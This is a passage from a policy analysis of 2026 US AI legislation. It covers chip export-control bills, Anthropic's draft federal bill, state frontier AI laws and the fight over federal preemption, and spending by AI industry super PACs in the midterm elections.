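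The committee's 42–2 vote makes Republicans look more united than they were. Sacks and the activist Laura Loomer opposed the bill. Steve Scalise, who as House majority leader had a large say in whether the bill reached the floor, had taken no position, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

Both sides wanted to beat China but disagreed about how. Supporters of the bill thought America was giving up a military advantage by selling China chips. Some opponents replied that the chips on offer were not the most advanced, and that selling them kept Beijing dependent on American technology. Nobody made a comparable argument that allowing fake nudes would help the people depicted in them.

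The bill also ran into trouble over the president's authority. Trump had just allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, so a vote for the bill could look like a vote against the deal. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported a more traditional objection from Darrell Issa, a California Republican who voted "present": "Congress is not a good regulator." He wanted any congressional review moved to the start of the licensing process so that it wouldn't hold up production.

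Nvidia also had the money to fight restrictions. In 2025 it lobbied successfully to remove an earlier measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill. The act would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling them abroad.

Supporters turned to the defence bill again in 2026. In July Banks got AI OVERWATCH into the Senate's version (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Two related bills joined it, and Beijing protested (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In September Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the provisions, according to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. As late as November the former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt was arguing in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the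 bill should pass without them.

Nvidia then became much less attractive to defend. On December 3 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced the Senate Banking Committee over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. Huang told senators he now believed that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, the door had to be "slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, was just as hostile.

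Scott had approved adding the three bills to the defence package shortly before the hearing began, so Huang's answers can't have changed his mind, though the scandal leading up to the hearing may have. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that fresh bipartisan criticism of Huang pushed lawmakers to back a package that had been in preparation for months. This fits Kingdon's account of a window of opportunity.

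The bills also threatened less of Nvidia's revenue than before. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December the company had stopped selling licensed H200 chips to China and was telling investors to expect no revenue there. At the hearing, Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's earlier bill, and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?"

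The package has three parts:

- AI OVERWATCH would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped overseas.
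- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch firm ASML, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules.

AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that all three acts are in the House text of the defence bill and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The text, dated December 8, also contains a water resources act and a forestry act (House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). To block the chip clauses, Trump would have to veto the whole bill.

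Most Americans also support restricting sales of the best chips to China, but the majority is smaller than Banks suggested when he said that over 60% opposed such sales. In the Reagan Institute survey he cited, 57% supported strict limits and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). A higher figure, 64%, came from a question about the general priorities of chip trade policy.

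Republicans who support chip controls may not support audits or licences. Warren separated the two subjects at the hearing. She promised to fight in the next Congress to rein in AI development, but said that whatever people thought of AI regulation, she had met no American who wanted China's military to have the technology.

### A narrow bill now or a broad one later

Some advocates want to pass whatever Congress will accept and build on it. Others fear that a small law will let politicians say they have dealt with AI. A simple model helps to show what they disagree about. Suppose a narrow law gives protection worth v and a broad law would add protection worth V. The chance of passing the broad law later is p if Congress does nothing now, and q if it passes the narrow law first. Passing the narrow law is then the better choice when

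v > (p − q) × V

Suppose the narrow law is worth 2 and the broad one 10. If the narrow law cuts the chance of a broad one from 30% to 20%, the expected loss is 1 and the narrow law is worth having. If it cuts the chance to 5%, the expected loss is 2.5 and advocates should wait. These invented numbers illustrate why the size of the narrow law matters less than its effect on the chance of a broad one.

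That effect can be positive, because a small law can create staff, records and habits that a bigger one needs. The Chip Security Act, for example, would help officials learn where chips are, which they would need to know before limiting very large training runs. The Take It Down Act helps less, because policing removal requests does little to prepare the FTC to judge whether a model can design a pathogen.

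There is little evidence that passing a small law uses up the political opportunity for stronger ones. Six weeks after Trump signed the Take It Down Act, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to protect state AI laws, and members have introduced many stronger bills since. Events in September 2026 look more worrying. Santaliz (2026), in *House votes to curb AI data center costs*, described the Ratepayer Protection Act as giving members a tangible response to a flashpoint before the midterms. In the same week, Kight and colleagues reported that House Republican leaders had given no sign of keeping the chamber in session to work on AI. The House might well have adjourned even without the Act.

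Waiting to pass a broad bill would also delay a narrow law that could be working in the meantime. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called in September for slower AI development, so a broad bill would have a powerful supporter in the new House. But unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans defy him, his veto makes a broad bill unlikely to become law for the next two years.

This favours narrow bills that leave other routes open, but not those that override state laws, because any protection the states lose must be subtracted from v.

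### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a discussion draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. It would put the Commerce Department in charge and override state laws on frontier AI, while leaving child-safety laws and some others in place.

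Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, set out the critics' case in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). The bill would let evaluators certify themselves and would never let the department set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The department also couldn't define what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress.

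To block a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI pointed out that the draft did not also require the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that blocking a model would probably become harder than it is under existing law.

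Anthropic has said less in the draft's defence. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough", promised to revise it, and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints. The draft has more in its favour than that. Hashim accepts that it improves on the FRONTIER Act in three areas: developers' security, models that escape containment, and the automation of AI research. After the administration's one-off restriction on Fable 5, Anthropic also had reason to want restrictions to require a judge's approval, which would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. The draft would suit Republicans such as Thune, who distrusts executive discretion, and Cruz, who wants uniform rules.

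The critics have the stronger argument on preemption. In the model above, v is modest because nobody oversees the checkers, and losing state laws reduces it further. The chance of a stronger law later, q, may also fall, because developers would already have the uniform rules they want from Congress and so have less reason to bargain. If Anthropic intends to support stronger proposals later, it could leave preemption for those proposals.

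The argument over courts is more even. A redraft could keep the judge but let the department impose a short pause while the case was heard, and require the judge to weigh the harm of release against the harm of delay. This would still protect Anthropic from an arbitrary ban, though the company would have to accept a delay of perhaps two weeks on weak evidence.

The draft may also have been written for the wrong Congress. It addressed Republican objections three weeks before Democrats won both chambers. A sponsor will still need Republican votes in 2027, but Democratic committee chairs will choose the starting text, and this draft contains little they would want.

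### Concessions and their cost

Sponsors can win over doubtful members by changing how a bill works without changing its subject. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless Congress renews it. A safe harbour protects a company from penalties or lawsuits if it follows specified steps.

| Concession | Objection it answers | Example | Cost in protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Rules crush small firms | The FRONTIER Act's duties fall on large developers | Misses small developers, who can do more each year as training gets cheaper |
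| Sunset clause | Law can't keep up with technology | The Blackwell ban lasts at least 18 months, down from two years in January's version | Opponents can wait for it to lapse |
| Safe harbour | Honest companies will face lawsuits | The Take It Down Act shields platforms that remove material in good faith | Companies may do only what earns the protection, or delete too much |
| Existing agency | Washington doesn't need another regulator | The FTC enforces the Take It Down Act | AI competes with the agency's other work |
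| Duty to consider | Congress shouldn't dictate to states | The Ratepayer Protection Act | Possibly no change at all |
| Court approval | Officials will abuse their power | Anthropic's draft | Delay while a dangerous model is in use |
| Product exemption | The definition covers harmless tools | State chatbot bills | The exempt product may be the one children use |

Using an existing agency is usually the least burdensome of these options, provided Congress funds specialist staff. A size threshold imposes little burden while only a handful of companies can train frontier models, but a fixed threshold works less well over time, so a sponsor should let officials adjust it.

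A sunset clause is risky because 41 senators, too few to repeal a law, can let it expire by filibustering its renewal. A sponsor could instead offer a compulsory review after two years, with the duty continuing unless Congress votes to end it. This would satisfy members who worry about outdated rules, though not those who simply oppose the law.

Making a bill stricter can also win votes. Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, including senior member Gregory Meeks, supported AI OVERWATCH after Mast accepted a two-year ban on the most powerful chips, according to Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026). Meeks had wanted to ban the H200 too but settled for a delay and congressional review. Two Republicans still voted no, and Issa voted present. Mast probably kept the other Republicans' votes partly by taking technical advice from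 the administration and by refusing, on a party-line vote, a Democratic amendment that would have criticised H200 sales, which Trump had approved.

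## Working through the states and bargaining over preemption

A sponsor who can't find 60 votes in the US Senate can take a similar bill to a state, where one party usually controls both chambers and the governor's office and a simple majority is generally enough. Once states pass such laws, an AI company that had wanted no rules starts to want a single national rule, and it may accept some duties in exchange for preemption of state laws.

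### Why state laws create demand for a federal one

In June 2025, while fighting the moratorium, Senator Marsha Blackburn gave the usual reason for turning to the states. She said the country needed a national standard, but until it had one, "it is our states that are standing in the gap", Nashville Scene reported.

A big state's law also has effects beyond its borders. Developers usually release the same model across the country, so a safety plan that OpenAI publishes to satisfy California is available to readers in Ohio too. Leaving California would mean giving up a huge market, so the best option for a developer that dislikes the state's law is an act of Congress that replaces it with rules the developer prefers.

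The more state laws differ, the more AI companies want a federal law that preempts them. Complying with ten copies of California's law costs a developer little more than complying with California's alone, while one state with conflicting requirements can be expensive. Advocates who copy an existing law get a bill that is easier to pass and defend, but companies would then concede less in exchange for uniform rules.

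### What Republican-led states did

Texas legislators began in December 2024 with a bill similar to Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems. Governor Greg Abbott signed a much narrower version in June 2025. Among other things, it bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully, or produce child sexual abuse material. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation. Intent is hard to prove, so the law requires little of an ordinary developer.

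Utah's HB 286 directly targeted frontier developers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, wanted them to publish safety and child-protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments, according to the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). The bill also included whistleblower protections. A House committee approved it unanimously.

On February 12, 2026, the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Officials had already spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, and a source told Axios (*Scoop*, February 15, 2026) that they offered no changes that would make it acceptable. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that the House majority leader then had the bill set aside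 and that it never received a final vote.

The bill's Senate sponsor said the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them when KUER (2026) asked. In Cabrera (2026), *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, House Speaker Mike Schultz objected to a state telling the federal government what to do on national security. That objection fits HB 286 poorly, because the bill placed duties on companies. But Schultz promised to pass Fiefia's other bill, which would require companion chatbots to remind children every hour that they aren't talking to a person.

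Tennessee's Senator Ken Yager, also a Republican, promoted a bill that covered both chatbots and frontier models. In testimony to a Senate committee, NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, called the bill's mandates "sweeping, vague, and unworkable" (NetChoice, 2026). On April 7 Yager told another committee that a White House phone call that morning had led to an amendment, and that the bill now covered "only chatbots" (Axios, *Scoop*, April 9, 2026). Nebraska legislators narrowed a Republican bill in the same way.

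Even the narrower Tennessee bill failed. Senators sent their version back to committee on April 15, the day before the House passed its own 94 to 0, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). The legislature instead sent the governor a separate chatbot safety act that had passed both chambers unanimously, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* concludes that chatbot bills have become the safer path for states. Florida is a partial exception. Ron DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights" would have given parents controls over their children's use of AI, reaffirmed protections against AI-generated sexual images and barred state offices from using Chinese AI tools. The White House still contacted Florida House Speaker Daniel Perez about opposing it, according to The Daily Signal's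 *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*.

The Florida Senate passed the bill in the regular session and again in a special session in April, but Perez refused both times to take it up. He argued that AI policy belonged at the federal level, according to WPTV's *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill*. DeSantis accused the House of "political shenanigans" and of giving in to big technology companies, according to Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* (2026). The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has since asked for new penalties on chatbot companies, according to Rohrer's *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (2026).

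The White House thus got much of what it wanted from preemption in four Republican states without conceding anything in return. But this pressure works only on politicians who need Trump's goodwill, and the states with the strictest frontier laws are run by Democrats, so it has done little to reduce the burden on developers, who must still comply with California's rules. Steering Republicans towards regulating chatbots does not always help companies either, since Tennessee's felony law on training companion chatbots is far harsher than anything in Fiefia's bill.

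### The polls behind the Utah and Tennessee bills

Encode AI, the advocacy group that had donated to Fiefia's campaign, paid for a poll on HB 286 with help from the Secure AI Project. The Secure AI Project's policy director told the Washington Examiner that 91% of Republicans and 91% of Democrats supported the bill (*Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*).

Other pollsters found weaker support when they asked broader questions. The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026) found that 63% of Utah Republicans supported states' right to regulate AI. The institute wants AI rules too, so it had no obvious reason to understate the figure. Sutherland Institute (2026), a Utah think tank, reported that voters broadly supported AI regulation but considered parents, technology companies and schools more responsible than government for children's safety. Most Utah Republicans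 probably did favour some state regulation, but the 91% figure is weak evidence of how many would have stayed in favour after hearing that Trump opposed the bill.

In Tennessee, Yager cited an Anchor Research survey of 503 likely voters. In it, 88% wanted developers to have safety protocols that manage critical risks and protect children, and 67% wanted the state to act without waiting for Congress, according to Upper Cumberland Business Journal's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths*. The article doesn't say who paid for the survey. The Washington Examiner reports that Encode and the Secure AI Project run a group called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which has promoted a commissioned poll with similar results. This is probably the same poll.

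The poll question combined child protection, which hardly anyone opposes, with catastrophic risk. When the White House objected, Yager kept the chatbot rules and gave up the frontier ones, and he couldn't tell from the poll how many voters would mind. A campaign that expects such pressure should poll voters on the frontier duties separately.

### What California and New York gave up

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model, and would have let the attorney general sue over serious harm. Scott Wiener, who wrote it, returned with SB 53, a weaker bill that relies on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers. An earlier version of SB 53 also required outside audits from 2030, but legislators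 removed that requirement before Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was weakened more heavily. The version legislators passed in June barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul's changes removed the ban on release, cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text into line with California's.

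Both governors therefore accepted disclosure duties but rejected powers to stop a model. This made it easy to comply with both laws, which weakened the case that a patchwork of state rules was stifling the industry. It also gave other states a template. In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which included the outside audits that California had dropped. Massachusetts legislators were debating their own bill in July, and a poll there found general support for steps such as reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours, according to GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026).

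### Washington's response after the moratorium

In November 2025, House Republican leaders looked for a way to put preemption into the annual defence bill, and Trump publicly called for it. Members of both parties objected, and in early December House majority leader Steve Scalise conceded that it would have to go elsewhere.

On December 11, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones within 90 days. States on the list could lose part of their federal broadband money. The order also directed advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state rules, with exemptions for child safety, data-centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI.

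The exemptions are narrower than many people assumed because they limit only what the advisers could propose to Congress, not the lawsuits or the funding conditions. When the Institute for Family Studies accused the White House of breaking a promise to leave child-safety laws alone in Utah, it relied more on officials' statements than on the order's text.

An order can't override a state law by itself, so the Justice Department has to show that the law violates the Constitution or a valid federal statute. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center contends that no agency can erase state AI laws either. Agencies can sometimes displace state law, but only when Congress has given them the power, and no statute clearly does so for AI models.

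#### The lawsuits

The order named only one law, Colorado's anti-discrimination statute. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the statute on April 9, 2026. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, objecting that the statute required companies to prevent discrimination but exempted algorithms designed to advance "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination".

A magistrate judge soon paused enforcement without ruling on whether the law was constitutional. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's own attorney general had asked him to suspend the case because legislators might replace the law. *Colorado's AI Law Blocked by Federal Judge Amid xAI Lawsuit* (2026), from the news aggregator PulseAugur, reports that the state has since passed a disclosure-only act that starts in January 2027.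 If so, the administration got most of what it wanted without winning a judgment.

In August the department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" photographs, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view but is not binding.

#### The funding threat and the framework

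The Commerce Department missed its March 11 deadline for the list. Virginia legislators still held back on AI bills because of the threat to broadband money, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). In Missouri, opponents of an AI liability bill warned that the state could lose $900 million. The missing list may have made the threat more effective, since legislators couldn't be sure which bills were safe.

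The White House sent Congress its legislative framework in March. Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) describes the frustration of state legislators who had already acted. Congress has not enacted the framework, but opponents of state bills could cite it. A few days after its release, NetChoice told Tennessee's senators that Yager's bill would conflict with "a clear federal policy favoring AI deregulation". At that point the policy consisted of an order to federal agencies and some advice to Congress, neither of which bound Tennessee.

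### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft that offered the states' supporters federal safety duties for large developers in exchange for preemption. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, though their attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", a word the draft does not distinguish from "preempted".

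Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the three state laws:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Outside audits | None | None | Required, with no licensing of auditors | Required every six months, by licensed auditors |
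| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |

The draft's main advance is licensing auditors, who would also assess whether a developer's precautions against catastrophic risk were adequate. But it would exempt any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, however powerful its model, whereas the state laws apply some duties to small frontier developers too. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that no federal agency could veto a release.

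Laws on how companies offer or use AI would survive, so DLA Piper expects in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that most rules on companion chatbots will remain in force. Tennessee's felony law is harder to classify. It punishes training a model for certain purposes, which sounds like development, but its aim is to stop people using such chatbots, so a court would have to decide whether it survives.

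Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which never reached the House floor. Trahan's revised version, which was before Congress in early December, no longer overrides stronger state laws.

### Floors and ceilings

A federal floor is a minimum standard that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling is the most they may require. If Congress required an annual audit as a floor, Illinois could still demand one every six months. Under a ceiling, Illinois could require no more than Congress did, even if annual audits turned out to miss serious problems.

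Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor into "a federal ceiling" and stop states from dealing with new harms. The 2025 moratorium was harsher because it restricted states while providing almost no federal protection. In the same article, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which is a useful test.

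To judge an offer, each side needs to compare it with what will happen without a deal. Advocates would keep the three frontier laws and could try to pass more, but the White House would keep pressing Republican states, and a court might strike a law down. Developers would keep complying with rules they have mostly adapted to, but would risk stricter ones in Illinois or Massachusetts. Governors who want to defend state authority do best with no deal. Democratic control of Congress from January makes a ceiling without strong duties less likely, while Trump's veto still protects developers from a strict floor. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible.

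### A three-year ceiling in exchange for audits

Suppose Congress offers a law like the June draft. It would match the states' disclosure rules at once, require audits from the second year, and stop states from regulating model development for three years. To illustrate the conflict with invented numbers, assume the state laws now provide 4 units of protection a year and cost developers 3 units, and that federal audits would add 2 units of protection and 1 of cost.

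| State laws over the three years | Protection: no deal / deal | Advocates' gain from the deal | Developers' cost: no deal / deal | Developers' gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay as they are | 12 / 16 | +4 | 9 / 11 | −2 |
| Get stricter each year | 18 / 16 | −2 | 15 / 11 | +4 |
| Courts strike them down after a year | 4 / 16 | +12 | 3 / 11 | −8 |

If state laws are going to get stricter, developers should want the deal and advocates should refuse it. The reverse is true if courts are going to strike the laws down. Nobody knows which will happen, so a bargain is possible. Suppose both sides put the chance of stricter laws at 60%, no change at 30% and defeat in court at 10%. The expected gain from the deal is then 1.2 for advocates and 1.0 for developers, so both should sign.

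If the chance of defeat in court rises to 30% and the chance of stricter laws falls to 40%, advocates want the deal more than before, with an expected gain of 4, but developers expect to lose 1.4 and will hold out for weaker duties. The Justice Department's lawsuits can therefore help the industry in negotiations before any judge rules on a law. A new audit law in Massachusetts would help advocates in the same way.

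Outside the two camps, licensed auditors would gain a guaranteed market. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois would lose the power to respond to a new danger in how companies train models. Illinois residents would gain least from the audits, because their state already requires them. If more states follow Illinois, the federal audits will be worth less as a concession. Advocates should then ask for something else, such as a federal power to delay a release.

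The model ends after three years. If the federal duties continued after that and the states got their powers back, advocates would do well. Developers would know this and lobby to renew the ceiling, though a filibuster could block the renewal.

### Signs of a bad deal

How Congress defines the state laws it would displace matters most. The 2025 moratorium covered rules on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, which could have included a state's rules on hiring software. The June draft's focus on "development" is much narrower, but American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questions where development ends and deployment begins. Vague wording can hurt developers too, because they might accept new federal duties and then spend the three years in court over whether a state's chatbot law still applied to them. Listing the displaced statutes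 by name, with a short description of similar future laws, would better protect both states and developers.

Money for enforcement is easy to overlook because it often sits in a different part of the bill. A ceiling can take effect without staff because companies can cite it in court, but audit requirements need people to license auditors and read their reports. The June draft would provide $100 million for CAISI, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). If Congress left that out, advocates would have traded working state laws for federal duties that nobody enforced. Developers also could not comply if the law required a licensed auditor and the office had licensed none. A sponsor can address both risks by delaying the ceiling until the first audits are complete and suspending it if the office loses its funding.

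A ceiling with no end date is the worst of the three for advocates, because they would need a new act of Congress to lift it, however much the technology had changed. A very short one is bad for developers, who would have to build a compliance system for federal rules and then prepare for states to regulate again. Three years is a plausible compromise if the duties start promptly. If the audits took two years to begin, advocates would get only one year of them in exchange for a three-year ban.

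## Campaign money and the 2026 elections

People with a stake in AI laws spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The money had little obvious effect on who won in November, though it may still affect how the winners vote.

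### How money changes a legislator's position

A group can change how Congress votes by helping to elect candidates who share its views. It pays for advertisements supporting them in races with an open seat or a weak incumbent. This is slow and expensive, and each win adds one vote out of 435 in the House.

A threat is cheaper because a group can attack one politician and frighten many others. Suppose a super PAC can afford to attack three of the hundred members who support an AI bill, and that an attack cuts a member's chance of re-election from 95% to 75%. Before anyone knows who the targets are, supporting the bill lowers each member's chance of re-election by an average of 0.6 percentage points. This risk is small, but few people base their vote on AI, so a member may gain even less by supporting the bill. Threats therefore work well on issues that few people vote on.

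Groups also reward members who have voted their way, usually with advertisements thanking them. Donors also find it easier to get meetings. In a field experiment that the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, an activist group asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting. Members and their senior staff took part more than three times as often when the group described the visitors as donors rather than only as constituents.

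### Fairshake, the model from cryptocurrency

The AI industry copied its approach from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies and investors. Fairshake raised $204 million for the 2024 elections, according to the Federal Election Commission. One affiliate, Defend American Jobs, spent $57 million on the campaigns, and another, Protect Progress, spent $34 million. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that crypto super PACs spent money on 58 candidates that year, 53 of whom won seats in Congress.

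Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was sceptical of cryptocurrency. When Brown lost, the group said that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". In July 2025 Congress passed a bipartisan law that the crypto industry wanted on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar). Fairshake was not solely responsible, since Trump also wanted the law, but other industries noticed the group's success.

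Fairshake's high success rate comes partly from backing candidates who were almost certain to win. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) describes how spending small sums on such candidates rewards friends and improves a group's record. In 2026 a Fairshake spokesman claimed 86 winners in 93 races. White found that the group had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races, one more than the average expected from tossing a coin. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million backed losers, and Brown returned to the Senate even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him.

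*Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) explained a year before the election why Fairshake's model might not suit AI. Few Americans own cryptocurrency, so Fairshake could campaign for it without much resistance from voters, whereas AI already worried many people in both parties.

### The two AI networks

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, closely follows Fairshake's plan and shares its spokesman, Josh Vlasto. Duong (2026) calls the two networks intertwined because the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its executives have funded both. Public First began a few months later as a counterweight. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, run it.

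The totals below come from FEC filings, as compiled on two pages of White's Citation Needed tracker, *Leading the Future* and *Public First*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Party committees | Think Big (Democrats), American Mission (Republicans) | Jobs and Democracy (Democrats), Defending Our Values (Republicans) |
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Public First Action, a nonprofit to which Anthropic gave $20 million; Anthropic executives and staff, about $3.2 million |
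| Aim | One national framework that overrides stricter state laws | Stronger safeguards and more transparency |
| Spending on federal candidates | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Spending against Republicans | None | $0.8 million |

Both networks say they have raised far more than these sums. Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed more than $140 million in April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First Action claimed $80 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Nonprofits in each network hold part of the additional money. As NOTUS explains, a nonprofit can praise or criticise a candidate's record on AI without naming its donors, provided it avoids phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat".

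Critics also accuse Leading the Future of hiding where its money goes. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog, complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big were unlawfully concealing whom they paid. The network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. Public First has a similar problem with its donors. Its committees name Public First Action as the source of much of their money, but most of Public First Action's donors are unknown.

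Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending its donation on elections, according to The Intercept's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The restriction has less effect than it seems to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for polling and lobbying and other donors' money for campaigns. Axios reported that the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy between April and June. Dario Amodei separately gave $1 million, without this restriction, to the Public First super PAC.

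Meta has its own committees. Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* describes one that supports friendly candidates in California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, that opposes strict AI rules in other states. An anonymous tracking site, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, had recorded $1.9 million in Meta spending by June. The real total is probably much higher, because candidates for state office report to state authorities, not the FEC.

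### Rewards for Republicans

In July 2026 Public First Action announced its $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed guardrails. It began with more than $7 million of advertising featuring Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Axios reported that further advertisements would show support for a dozen Republicans who had backed bills to tighten control of chips and other sensitive technology, and for members who had worked to keep preemption out of the defence bill. Some of the money would pay for polls of conservatives.

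Hawley was not on the ballot in 2026, so the advertisements about him could only reward him and show other Republicans that they might get similar support. Recipients did not have to do much in return. Cotton, for example, is known for export controls, and the project did not require him to support audits or testing.

Donalds is a stranger choice because both sides have backed him. In February, Leading the Future was putting $5 million towards his campaign for governor of Florida, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Five months later, the rival network was advertising him as a supporter of AI rules. At least one of them has probably misjudged him, and a politician who can get campaign support from both sides has little reason to choose between them.

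### Alex Bores and the most expensive House primary

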